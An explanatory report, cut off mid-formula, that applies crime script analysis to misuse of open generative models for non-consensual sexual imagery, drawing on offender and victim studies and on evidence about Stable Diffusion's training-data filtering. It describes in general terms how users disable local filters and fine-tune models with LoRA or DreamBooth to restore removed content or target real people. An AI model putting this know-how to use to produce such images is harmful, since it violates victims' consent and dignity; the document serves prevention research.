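# Crime script analysis of the misuse of open generative models

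## Crime scripts and open generative models

Crime script analysis is a method in criminology for describing how people commit a particular kind of offence. The analyst writes a crime script, an ordered account of the actions, people, tools and places that the offence requires, from preparation to aftermath. The main use of a script is prevention. Each step an offender has to complete is a possible intervention point, where someone else can make the offence harder, riskier or less rewarding.

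Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Offenders use them, among other things, to make synthetic intimate imagery (AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of a real person who did not consent) and to run frauds. Some of these models are provider-run, meaning that users can reach them only through the provider's service, where the provider can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts. Others are open-weight models, or open models for short, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In a crime script that involves a provider-run model, the provider is present at the step where the model produces the image or message. When an offender runs an open model on their own computer, usually nobody else is present at that step, so prevention has to focus on earlier and later ones.

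### From the restaurant to the subway

The word "script" comes from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand stories, which leave most things out. A reader who learns that a man ordered soup and left a large tip assumes that he sat down, ate and paid. Schank and Abelson proposed that people fill these gaps from stored sequences for familiar situations. Their stock example was the restaurant: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) soon provided some experimental support. When people were asked to describe routine activities such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a dentist, their descriptions largely agreed on the characters, the props, the actions and their order.

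In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea of a script to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He wanted to help situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it rather than the offender's character. It works best when its designers know in detail how people carry out the crime. For many crimes they knew only parts of the process, so they concentrated on those, such as how offenders choose targets. Practised offenders also work fast and without much deliberation, which makes a crime look simpler than it is.

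Cornish used Leddo and Abelson's "universal script" as his template, a list of general scenes that recur in almost any purposeful activity. He applied it to a subway mugging that the crime prevention researcher Paul Ekblom had already broken into steps. The table shows the result and adds a third column that groups the scenes into four broader stages suited to offences involving generated content.

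| Scene in the universal script | Subway mugging | Broader stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Meet and agree on a hunting ground | Preparation (the planning) and acquisition (any tools) |
| Entry | Enter the underground system | Acquisition |
| Precondition | Travel to the hunting ground; wait or circulate there | Acquisition |
| Instrumental precondition | Select a victim and a moment | Preparation |
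| Instrumental initiation | Close in | Execution |
| Instrumental actualization | Strike, and press home the attack | Execution |
| Doing | Take money and jewellery | Execution |
| Postcondition | Escape from the scene | Exit |
| Exit | Leave the system | Exit |

The template has nine scenes, and the mugging script uses all of them. Worked scripts often show fewer, because analysts merge scenes or leave out empty ones. *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis at University College London, reproduces Cornish's script for taking a car, with only seven scenes. Scripts can also continue past the last scene. Cornish left out the disposal of the stolen jewellery and credit cards for brevity, although much of the mugger's money comes from it.

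The universal script is the most general level. Below it, in increasing order of specificity, are the metascript (theft of property, in the mugging example), the protoscript (robbery), the script in the narrow sense (robbery from the person) and the track, which is one specific version of an offence (the subway mugging itself). Cornish advised analysts to start with one instance of one crime and to generalise late and reluctantly. He warned that even different kinds of joyriding may involve different types of car, which a measure designed for joyriding in general may miss. The same caution applies to synthetic intimate imagery. Making an image with a ready-made website and making one with a downloaded model are two tracks. They can produce much the same picture, but they require different skills, and different companies are in a position to interfere.

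### Four stages for generated content

Nine scenes are too many for comparing offences as different as a faked nude photograph and a months-long romance fraud, but four are enough. Preparation is choosing a target and planning. Acquisition is getting the tool and the source material, such as photographs of the person or a recording of a voice. Execution is making the content and using it. Exit covers cashing out, concealment and whatever persists afterwards.

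This is a simplification, and the table shows where it fits poorly. The mugger enters the subway before picking a victim, whereas someone who wants a sexual image of a particular classmate has chosen the target before looking for any tool. Selecting a victim therefore moves up into preparation. The exit stage lasts longer than in a mugging, which ends when the mugger leaves the station, because copies of an image can circulate long after the person who made it has lost interest.

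A script with four stages, however, shows fewer intervention points than one with nine. The execution stage combines producing an image with sending it to other people, and a messaging platform that could stop the sending may have no control over the production. The stages are useful for comparing offences, but to design a measure, an analyst still has to list the individual actions within each stage.

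### How an analyst builds a script

An analyst applying the bottom-up procedure to court files on synthetic intimate imagery starts with a single case. They divide the account into actions, put them in order, and note who carried out each one, with what and where. They then compare the actions with the template and look for empty scenes. Cornish thought this the chief advantage of using a general template over "extracting" a plan from the data, since an empty scene prompts the analyst to ask questions they would never ask from the file alone. As the analyst adds more cases, the actions that recur form the core of the track, and those that differ are recorded as variants. A case that fits badly may belong to another track.

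Each kind of source has its own limits. Court files focus on what the prosecution had to prove, and may omit how the defendant heard of the tool. Cornish saw the same problem with professional car theft, where police interest in detection drew more attention to how thieves disguise a vehicle than to information that would help prevent the theft. Interviews can cover the earlier steps if the questions are specific. Cornish suggested starting with free recall, then probing actively, and asking offenders to describe particular occasions rather than what they "usually" do. Forum posts are likely to have the most detail on acquisition, because people use such forums largely to swap advice about tools. But they over-represent people who like to post, some of whom boast.

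A crime script should also include failed attempts. Cornish examined how the theft of a fast car for performance driving could fail at each scene. The thief might forget a tool, find the car park closed, attract the attention of security, see no car of the right model, meet the returning driver, be unable to break in, discover that the car is immobilised, hit a wall while reversing out, or reach the exit after the gates have shut. Some of these failures are bad luck, but a car park manager or a manufacturer could cause others deliberately.

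### Attaching preventive measures to the steps

After listing the steps of a crime, the analyst considers what would interfere with each. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, part of a guide for police analysts, does this for joyriding. It lists controls on the sale of duplicate keys and similar equipment to keep offenders from getting tools. It then lists barriers, attendants and few entrances to keep them out of the car park, cameras and patrols to deter loitering, and vehicle alarms and immobilisers to prevent the theft itself. For the aftermath, it lists tracking systems and surveillance of the places where joyriders dump cars. Most of these measures apply before or after what the law would call the theft.

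The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sorts measures under five headings: increase the effort (steering locks), increase the risks (neighbourhood watch), reduce the rewards (unmarked bullion trucks), reduce provocations (efficient queues) and remove excuses (written rental agreements). These headings also apply fairly well to generated content. A website that stops listing models of a named woman makes her harder to target. An operator that keeps logs makes its service riskier to misuse. Removing a posted image quickly reduces the reward, and taking down advertisements that invite people to "undress" acquaintances removes a provocation. A plain notice at the point of upload, saying that sexual images of people who have not agreed are forbidden, makes it harder to claim ignorance.

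Provocations were a late addition to the list. Clarke's 1997 version had sixteen techniques, nearly all about opportunity. The psychologist Richard Wortley objected that situations also create the wish to offend, through prompts, social pressure, permission and provocation. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, reluctantly accepted part of this objection and expanded the list to twenty-five. Their default remained the "predatory" offender, who arrives ready to offend and weighs effort, risk and reward. They added a "mundane" offender, who has scruples and needs an excuse, and a "provoked" offender, whom the situation makes ready to offend. They doubted that measures aimed at these two would do much about serious and persistent crime. A fraud crew looks like the default case, but a teenager who tries an app on a classmate's photograph may well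 be closer to the mundane offender. If so, the inexpensive measures under "remove excuses" could matter more for synthetic imagery than Cornish and Clarke expected them to matter for crime in general.

Situational prevention was developed for physical places, so applying it online requires deciding what counts as a place there. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, argued that much of computer security is already situational prevention under other names. Passwords and firewalls harden targets, users who flag illegal content provide informal surveillance as neighbours do on a street, and enforced terms of service set out the conduct expected of visitors. They also redefined the term "cyberplace" by location, state and function, so that analysts could identify the websites, services and software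 most at risk of attracting crime. On that view, a download page for models is a place with a manager, much like a car park.

The standing objection to all such measures is displacement, in which offenders shift to another tool, place, target or method after one is blocked. Scripts offer a way to think about displacement before it happens. Cornish divided "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, into five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. He pictured each scene as a cube on an axle, with a different method on each face. If every scene has just two methods, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes from start to finish. Blocking one method in one scene leaves 16 routes, and blocking both methods in any one scene leaves none. Real offences have more methods per scene, and many of the combinations would never work, so the numbers only illustrate the logic. The example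 still shows why it helps to look for a scene with few substitutes. Displacement is a possibility to check in each case. A measure can also have the opposite effect and reduce crimes that it did not target, which criminologists call a "diffusion of benefits".

### Doubts about the method

The data for crime scripts are often thin. When Cornish tried to build a script from existing interviews with car thieves, he found gaps and could not always tell which track a detail belonged to. The problem is probably worse for synthetic intimate imagery. If someone makes an image and never shows it to anyone, there is no complainant and no case file, so scripts built from prosecutions will over-represent people who distributed their images or were caught in some other way. It helps to use several kinds of source and to mark which steps rest on evidence and which the analyst has inferred, so that readers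 don't mistake inferences for findings.

A second complaint is that scripts force crime into a straight line. Cornish wrote from the start that scenes need not follow a fixed order. Offenders skip scenes, reorder them, run some in parallel and improvise when they hit an obstacle, which happens often because an offence needs the participation of people who are unwilling or unaware. The cubes on the axle were meant to show this flexibility. This is a reasonable answer, but allowing for every variation makes a script impractical. Ten decision points with three options at each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different routes, too many for any trust-and-safety team to plan against. In practice, analysts map only the few routes that recur and accept that the script will become outdated.

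The term "script" is also used inconsistently. Schank and Abelson meant knowledge in a person's head, while crime analysts mostly mean a written description. Dehghanniri collected definitions from the literature and found that some authors treat a script as the sequence of actions in a crime, and others as a framework for understanding the process, an inventory of the skills and resources it requires, or an account of the offender's decisions. The difference matters in practice because a court file records what a person did on one occasion, but not what else that person knew how to do. Whether blocking a method will achieve anything depends on those unused alternatives. It is safest to treat a script as the analyst's summary of what offenders have been seen to do, and not as a description of their minds or a complete list of methods.

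The quality of the scripts is also a problem, because crime scripting has become popular without becoming much more methodical. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. Few authors explain how they derived the steps from their material, and Dehghanniri concluded that many scripts came from intuition.

To test intuition, the thesis had twenty-one people watch the same security-camera footage of an armed robbery, in which a man points a rifle at two shop employees, and each independently write a script of it. Their combined steps fell into forty classes of activity. All the scripts included something about the key stages, but they differed widely in how much of the event they captured. Analysts who piece together an offence from partial records of many cases are unlikely to agree more than these people did after watching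 one short film with nothing hidden from them.

In a second experiment, Dehghanniri showed participants a bank card theft and varied what they knew about the script's purpose. One group's purpose concerned cash machines, another's concerned security cameras, and a third group served as the control. Participants tended to include details they believed relevant to their purpose and leave out others. This selectivity misleads anyone who takes the script for a neutral record, but a script written for an app store should focus on what the store can see. Dehghanniri recommends telling scripters the purpose in advance and using a more structured procedure. Hervé Borrion had earlier proposed twelve criteria for judging scripts, including completeness, parsimony, traceability and accuracy. Completeness and parsimony conflict here, because leaving out details makes a script more parsimonious but less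 complete.

Making a crime script more complete can reveal new ways to prevent the crime. Dehghanniri took an existing script of an employee who uses colleagues' computers to authorise fictitious invoices, asked what other people in the firm do, and added a step in which the firm confirms each new invoice. This suggested a measure missing from the original list, sending confirmation requests and alerts to both the issuer and the issuer's manager. The fraudster would then have to erase traces in four places. Offences with generated content pass through model hosts, app stores and payment companies, and a script that lists only the offender's actions will leave out most of the points at which one of those firms could notice something wrong.

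### Open models and their supply chain

An open model usually passes through several parties before it reaches its user. The developer trains it and publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces, as Stability AI did in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A model host, such as Civitai or Hugging Face, stores the files and lets people search for and download them. Modifiers adapt the model to a purpose and often upload the result to a host. App operators offer the model through a website, phone app or chat bot, so that customers need no technical knowledge. One person can fill several of these roles, including the user's, and a user with a capable computer can skip the app.

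Modifiers mostly work by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples to change what it produces. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the parameters and takes a lot of computing power. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter needs much less. The adapter is a small add-on file that enables a model to reproduce a particular person, style or subject. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. Take a grid *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin grids, *B* with 1,000 rows and 10 columns and *A* with 10 rows and 1,000 columns. The model then runs with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The product *BA* is as large as *W*, but the modifier trains and stores only the 20,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, 2 per cent of the number in *W*. One person can therefore make an adapter at home and share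 it easily. An adapter works only with the base model that its maker trained it for, or a closely related one.

Developers lose much of their control over a model when they release it openly. Before release, a developer can decide what goes into the training data and what the model will readily produce. Afterwards, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a licence can forbid a use without preventing it. A host can remove a file from its listings, but not from the machines of people who already have it. The app operator, however, has the most control because every request and uploaded photograph passes through its servers.

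"Open" describes the model, not how a particular user reaches it. A nudify service is a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. It may run on an open model, but its customers use it like any other provider-run service. Its operator could filter requests, log use and suspend accounts, but has built a business on not doing so. The finished image seldom shows which model made it. A count of fake nudes in schools, or of cloned voices in fraud reports, is therefore evidence about generative AI in general, and about open models only when someone has traced the tool.

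### Two scripts, and a facilitator

The buyer and the operator of a nudify service follow different scripts. The buyer prepares by choosing a victim. Acquisition means obtaining a photograph and finding the service, and execution means having the image made and then keeping it, showing it or threatening someone with it. The buyer exits by hiding the traces or leaving the image in circulation. The operator prepares by deciding that the service can make money, then acquires a model, servers and a way of taking payment. In the execution stage, the operator attracts customers and sells to them, and may never learn who the victims are. The operator exits by withdrawing the proceeds or reopening under a new name after a ban.

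In Cornish's account of complex crimes, different people often perform the separate scenes, each scene can be a script in its own right, and scripts can join end to end, as when a joyrider's abandoned car becomes the starting point for a ringer. The user's script and the operator's meet when the user buys the service. A payment company that drops the service reduces the operator's reward and increases the user's effort. One operator serves many users, so closing a service interrupts every script that depended on it, at least until the users find another service.

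The developer of the underlying open model is not an offender in either script. Cornish used the word "facilitators" for things that help a crime along, such as cars and guns, and a lawfully released model fits that category. A step in a script is something a person does in pursuit of the offence. Releasing the model is not such a step, because the developer did it once, for other reasons, before any particular victim was involved, and the same files serve illustrators and researchers. If making a useful thing available counted as a step, the camera manufacturer and the internet provider would also have steps in the script, which would no longer distinguish the people committing the offence from everyone they rely on. The offender's step is obtaining the model or access to a service that runs it.

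Release of a model can be classed as a facilitator and still be a target for prevention. The joyriding table includes a measure for the sale of duplicate keys, even though locksmiths are not the car thieves. Situational prevention focuses on whoever is well placed to change the circumstances, whether or not they are to blame. The law sometimes covers tools too. Cornish observed that offences such as conspiracy, aiding and abetting, and "going equipped" each attach to a particular part of the crime-commission process. Going equipped punishes a person for carrying tools with a theft in mind, before the theft takes place. The hard cases lie between the general-purpose model and the finished image. Somebody who trains an adapter on one real woman's photographs so that others can make sexual pictures of her has a target and a purpose, and is following a script of their own, whether or not local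 law defines this as an offence.

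## Image-based sexual abuse before and after generative AI

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making or sharing sexual images of a person without their consent, or threatening to do so. People did this long before they could generate images, and a crime script from that period is a useful baseline. In *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, O'Hara, Ko, Mazerolle and colleagues (2020) studied "retribution-style" abuse, in which adults misuse intimate images of a current or former partner. As far as they knew, theirs was the first crime script for this kind of abuse.

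### Eighteen offenders in New Zealand

The researchers searched the website of the District Court of New Zealand for "Harmful Digital Communications", the name of a 2015 Act, and found 83 documents. They removed regulatory documents, family and civil cases and duplicates, and read the 41 transcripts tagged as criminal. Further screening left 19 transcripts covering 18 offenders, one of whom had two hearings. The published counts do not add up, because the researchers report excluding 26 of the 41 transcripts, which would leave 15 rather than 19.

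Seventeen of the offenders were men, and in 17 cases the images were originally taken with consent. Because the screening excluded acquaintances with no romantic or sexual history with the victim, every offender in the sample had such a history, and the study cannot show how much it matters.

The researchers coded the transcripts using a table that Chiu and Leclerc had made for sexual offences by acquaintances, with headings such as setting, approach and interaction. They then compared the cases to find common patterns. Chiu and Leclerc's sequence of stages did not fit, so the researchers borrowed eight stages from a script of child sexual abuse and added a "prehistory" of offender and victim at the start.

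This produced three tracks. In the threats track, the offender already has intimate images and uses them to threaten the victim, or publishes them. In the phone-access track, the offender gets into an unattended or unlocked phone, finds images and sends them from the victim's own account. In the covert-filming track, the offender secretly records the victim in a bedroom or bathroom. This last track seems to rest on a single case, so it is more a case summary than a pattern.

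The threats track usually begins with a relationship that is breaking down, and sometimes with a violent one. One man shared his partner's images two days after assaulting her. At entry to the setting, the offender is in touch with the victim by text or social media and has the images on a phone. At initiation, the offender confronts the victim to restore the relationship, demand money or sex, or control whom the victim sees. Some offenders skip the confrontation and only contemplate sharing. In the two continuation stages, the offender opens the stored images, then decides which to use, who should see them, what to write with them and where to post them. Five of the 18 offenders added private or identifying information about the victim.

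In the actualisation stage, the offender threatens or blackmails the victim. One offender extorted sex in this way for some time. In the completion stage, the victim refuses, pays, ignores the threat or tries to get the images taken down. The outcomes stage covers how long the images stay online and what other people do with them, such as saving them or contacting the victim for sexual services. In the post-condition stage, the offender may continue the abuse, insist that the victim consented to the pictures, try to reconcile with the victim or hide the circumstances from the police. The script is largely about publication but has no separate stage for it.

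O'Hara and colleagues proposed measures for every stage:

- **Prehistory:** education about consent, break-ups and the signs of abuse, and police support for people who report it.
- **Set-up:** tighter technical controls on platforms, including prompts to log out.
- **Approach:** compulsory two-step authentication, keeping intimate pictures out of cloud back-ups, and even deleting them from a recipient's phone on the sender's terms. Police could also remove excuses by publicising that neither drink nor the victim's earlier consent earns leniency.
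- **Threats and completion:** immediate removal by platforms and fast police intervention.
- **Exit:** friends who refuse to pass the images on, help the victim keep evidence and work to get them out of search results.

The researchers expected measures taken before the offender goes online to work best, because the police have much less control afterwards. They did not test any of these measures, and their data cover only offenders who reached court.

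### The same track with a synthetic image

The comparison below builds on the New Zealand script but is not a finding of that study. With a generative tool, the offender no longer needs an intimate image, a past relationship or access to anyone's phone. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined AI-made sexual images on the anonymous forum 4chan and concluded that one ordinary photograph is now enough. Faked sexual images predate generative AI. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, contrasts earlier manual editing, which took individual labour, with a Telegram bot that needed five to seven seconds.

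| Step | Threats track in 2020 | With a synthetic image | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation: choosing a target | A partner or ex-partner, often during a break-up | Anyone of whom the offender has a photograph | Relationship education and policing of known abusers reach a smaller share of offenders |
| Acquisition: source material | Intimate images, usually consensual when taken | An ordinary photograph | Securing or deleting intimate images loses most of its value |
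| Acquisition: tool | A phone | A model, a nudify service or a person willing to make the image | New points: model host, app store, service operator, payment company |
| Execution: making the image | The image already exists | The tool produces it | New point: an operator can refuse or log the request, but not when an open model runs on the offender's computer |
| Execution: threat | To publish | To publish, or to make an image in the first place | Survives |
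| Execution: publication | Social media, email, messages | The same | Survives |
| Exit | Copies persist | Copies persist, and the offender can make more | Removal survives but is weaker |

Most of the measures that no longer work against AI-generated images asked potential victims to protect their own pictures. The equivalent advice today would be to have no photographs online, which few people could follow. Offenders still use the older tracks, however, so phone security still protects people whose real images someone might steal.

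Removing images was an imperfect remedy even before generative AI. One New Zealand offender shared images after learning that the victim's takedown requests had succeeded. An offender with a generator can respond to every takedown with new images, so removing images without also cutting off the tool may achieve little against a determined person. Because the offender needs a tool, it is also possible to intervene before any image exists. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found downloadable models of specific people, including Instagram users without significant followings, and a host can delist such a model before anyone uses it.

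The table is still based on one person carrying out the whole script. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, "requesters" post a photograph and say what they want, and "providers" with the necessary skills make the image and post it in reply. This division of work is a separate track of the script. Requesters need no tool and pay nobody, so measures aimed at app stores and payment companies do not affect them. The forum's operator is best placed to intervene.

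People who ask others for an image do not always get one. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed a long-running discussion on another 4chan board and could match only 62 of 17,702 requests for images to a reply that met them. The software read only text and probably missed some replies, but the gap is so large that most requesters there must have left without the image they wanted. Some may have learned to make images themselves. Among the named users, 71 moved from another role into posting generated images during the study, and 40 of those had earlier dealt with someone who taught methods or shared tools. This does not show that teaching caused the change, because there are no figures for users who got the same help and never made anything. The pattern still suggests that the table lacks a step between wanting an image and being able to make one.

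### How well offenders' accounts fit

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found the participants, so the sample includes only perpetrators willing to admit to a researcher what they did. Much of what they described fits the rewritten script. They found websites through ordinary searches, or ran an app on pictures from an ex-partner's Facebook page. Eight victims had received threats to create an image, a kind of threat the 2020 script does not include. Victims named ex-partners as perpetrators, but also friends, a classmate and strangers.

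The interviews do not show which models the tools ran on. Cui and colleagues provide better evidence about open models. Their detection software attributed two-thirds of the videos they collected to Wan, an open video model.

Studies disagree about who the targets are. Cui and colleagues classified 55.8 per cent of 24,105 items as showing people who were not celebrities, against 4.7 per cent in earlier research, and concluded that the practice had shifted towards private individuals. They also note that the best-known site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets, so part of the difference may come from the sites' rules. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues analysed, posts requesting celebrities outnumbered posts requesting people known in real life by 6,098 to 190. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, coded 134 Reddit posts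 about specific cases, of which half involved friends or acquaintances, 28 per cent strangers and 19 per cent current or former intimate partners. These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers looked, but the studies agree that many offenders have no past relationship with the victim. The rewritten script relies only on that finding.

The script fits worst where the offender never shares the image. All ten of Flynn's perpetrators had both made and shared images, but one man in Le and Döring's sample said he had neither shared nor kept his. If that is true, his script ended at the making stage. There would have been no image to remove and no threat to respond to, so only a measure at the tool or earlier would have affected him. Others were found out at home. One woman discovered her partner's images on a shared laptop, and a man found a folder on his brother's computer. Bystanders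 started 46 per cent of the threads, often to ask what they should do. Le and Döring did not screen for invented posts, so individual stories may be invented.

### Harm to victims

Estimates of how many people experience this abuse depend on how it is defined. In an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, Flynn and others found that 14 per cent had been targeted by someone who made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them, including images edited without AI. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2 per cent said someone had generated intimate images of them.

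The victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed described humiliation, helplessness and a loss of control over who saw them. One was at work when she learned from other people's messages that someone had opened an account in her name, using both her own pictures and fakes. Another said her ex-partner had meant to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him. She saw the images as a continuation of his control. In the threads Le and Döring studied, a woman whose partner had secretly made images of her felt violated and no longer knew whether to stay. A man paid blackmailers repeatedly because he dreaded his family seeing the videos. When his cousin told the story on Reddit, some commenters doubted that the videos were fake, which helps explain why knowing an image is fake does little to protect a victim.

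Some victims played down what had happened because nobody had hurt them physically. Three of the Australian victims tried to report to the police, who took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and another to delete the photo. None of the ten perpetrators had faced a legal penalty. Situational prevention tries to increase the risk to offenders, which was close to zero for this group.

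### Motives and the calculating offender

O'Hara and colleagues based their script on the rational choice perspective, in which offenders weigh benefits against drawbacks, though imperfectly and often under the influence of anger or alcohol. Flynn and colleagues identified four motives: money, causing harm, peer reinforcement and curiosity. Only victims mentioned money and only perpetrators mentioned curiosity, which may reflect people's preference for flattering accounts of themselves.

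Offenders who seek money best fit the idea of a calculating offender. In four cases, someone met the victim online, had a conversation in which the victim shared no sexual content, and then demanded payment to withhold fake images. Measures that reduce the reward make sense in such cases, such as blocking the payment or warning the victim's friends that a fake may arrive.

In the interviews, revenge was mixed with calculation. One man said he had felt "out of control" after a break-up, yet he considered pornography websites, decided against them and sent the images to WhatsApp groups connected with his and the victim's workplace. Another avoided pictures that others could trace to him. These men seem to have acted out of anger but chosen their methods by ordinary calculation. They resemble Cornish and Clarke's "provoked" offender, and the older advice about break-ups still applies to them.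 They may also respond to risk, so a service that keeps logs could deter them more than one would expect given their anger.

Among peers, the reward is the audience's reaction. Some of the Australian men made sexual images of male friends as a joke, and one enjoyed his friends' admiration for his skill more than the picture itself. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues labelled 21,662 posts as praise and 3,754 as criticism. In an online group of up to 20 people who altered a woman's pictures, a couple of members objected, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had posted the originals herself. Criminologists call such reasoning neutralisation, a justification that lets people break a rule they otherwise accept. Measures that remove excuses are well suited to countering it, as are group members willing to object more than once.

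Curiosity is harder to address after an image has been made, because the reward comes when the image appears. One participant described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create it. Removing the image later does not undo that reward, so prevention has to make the tool harder to find or use. Several perpetrators stressed how easy it had been, but this is weak evidence that difficulty would have stopped them, because blaming the technology is also a convenient excuse, as Flynn points out in Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*. All of the curious participants also went on to share their images, so curiosity cannot have been their only motive.

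A tool's refusals can backfire. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of whom did not report making images of real people without consent. Some interviewees had become interested after running into a safety filter. Filters may still stop far more people than they attract, but these studies measured neither number.

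Flynn's four motives do not include sexual gratification, but Le and Döring found it to be the main motive in five of their seven detailed threads. It was also among the motives of the three people in Mink and colleagues' sample who admitted making non-consensual images. People may find this motive easier to admit on an anonymous forum than to an interviewer. One Reddit poster called the habit an addiction, and another described guilt so severe that he had thought about suicide. Legal risk may do little to deter someone who feels compelled and expects nobody to find out. Treatment might help. A service that refuses the request might also help, unless the offender has an open model at home.

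The rational choice perspective can accommodate all of these motives, partly because admiration and amusement count as benefits, just as money does. Testing it properly would require observing whether people stop when the offence becomes harder or riskier, which was not possible in the interviews. The forum evidence hints that some people respond to risk by changing where they share images rather than giving them up. Many of the users whom Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about new laws and dismissed them, but some experienced members moved their more extreme material to private channels, citing the law as a reason.

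## Developer safeguards in Stable Diffusion, Wan and Grok

The developer of a generative model makes its most important decisions before any offender is involved. It chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the parameters or keep them and run the model as a service. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, Alibaba's video model Wan and xAI's chatbot Grok resulted from different decisions, and people have used all three to make sexual images of others without their consent.

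### Two versions of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1 appeared in August 2022, four months after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator that it kept on its own servers. OpenAI said it had filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual content out of the model, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025).

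Stability AI also took precautions. It ran a beta test, attached a licence and a user agreement, and supplied a filter that blocked sexual images. But the filter was separate software running on the user's own computer, so the user could switch it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves output filters off its list of safeguards specific to open models for this reason. The training data mattered more. Stability AI had used LAION-5B, a lightly curated collection of captioned images from the web that included pornography and, as a researcher showed in late 2023, child sexual abuse material. The model could therefore depict nudity without further training. A month after its release, a fine-tuning technique called DreamBooth let users add a particular person's likeness from a few ordinary photographs, so the possible targets were no longer mainly celebrities.

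In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2. It trained the model on a subset of the same collection, after removing images that an automated detector scored as adult. Kamachee and colleagues later compared the two versions and their successor, SDXL, on Civitai, a site that hosts models. They searched for images using three terms for sexual content, and counted the fine-tuned models with a sexual-content tag. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

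| | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual images filtered from training data | Hardly | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Search hits for sexual content | Over 179,345 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Sexual-content models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models (calculated) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

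The search hits are the least useful figures, although they are the most striking. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the true totals for version 1 and SDXL are higher. There is also no matching count of ordinary images, so it is impossible to tell how much of version 2's unpopularity was specific to sexual content.

Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, but it also has about 81 times as many other models. The ratio of sexual models to other models is therefore only about 2.5 times as high for version 1 (0.49, compared with 0.20 for version 2). Most of the raw gap exists because people built far more models of every kind on version 1.

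Filtering seems to have contributed to version 2's lower popularity, so subtracting the whole difference in popularity would understate its effect. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said that people had "abandoned" version 2 because it could not produce sexual content. Since adapters are tied to their base model, each maker who stayed with version 1 gave others a reason to stay too. Filtering cut the number of sexual models by a factor of 199 if it caused the whole difference in popularity, and by a factor of about 2.5 if it caused none of it. Even the lower figure assumes that nothing else about version 2 put off makers of sexual content in particular. That assumption may not hold, because another Reddit user complained that version 2 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity, and a model that cannot draw celebrities is less useful for faking pictures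 of them.

SDXL has roughly a third as many ordinary models as version 1 but a higher proportion of sexual ones, so the proportion does not simply rise with popularity. Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images after the backlash against version 2. They may well be right, but the company published no details, and the heavy sexual use of SDXL is a large part of the reason for thinking so. That use therefore can't also be independent proof that filtering works.

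This evidence has a bigger gap on prevention, because the Civitai counts would look much the same if filtering had prevented no abuse and only displaced it to another model. Version 1 stayed available throughout, so anyone who found version 2 useless for sexual images could go back to it.

### What data filtering costs an offender

Popularity on Civitai reflects what ordinary users chose to do, whereas *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested what a determined person could do. Child-safety groups recommend removing images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. The study tested this defense by training models from scratch with and without pictures of children. For legal and ethical reasons, it used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden image,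 a child wearing glasses.

Filtering was hard to do thoroughly. The researchers tried more than 20 automated ways of detecting children, and the best found 94 per cent of them. Large training sets contain billions of images, so the remaining 6 per cent would run to millions. Users needed only a few more attempts to get the stand-in from the filtered models, and fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difference. The researchers then simulated a perfect filter by asking an early version of Stable Diffusion for a Pokémon character created after Stability AI trained it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but fine-tuning did. They concluded that filtering children out gives limited protection to provider-run models and none to open ones.

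Their way of measuring difficulty is useful beyond this one experiment. They express the time an offender needs as

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*,

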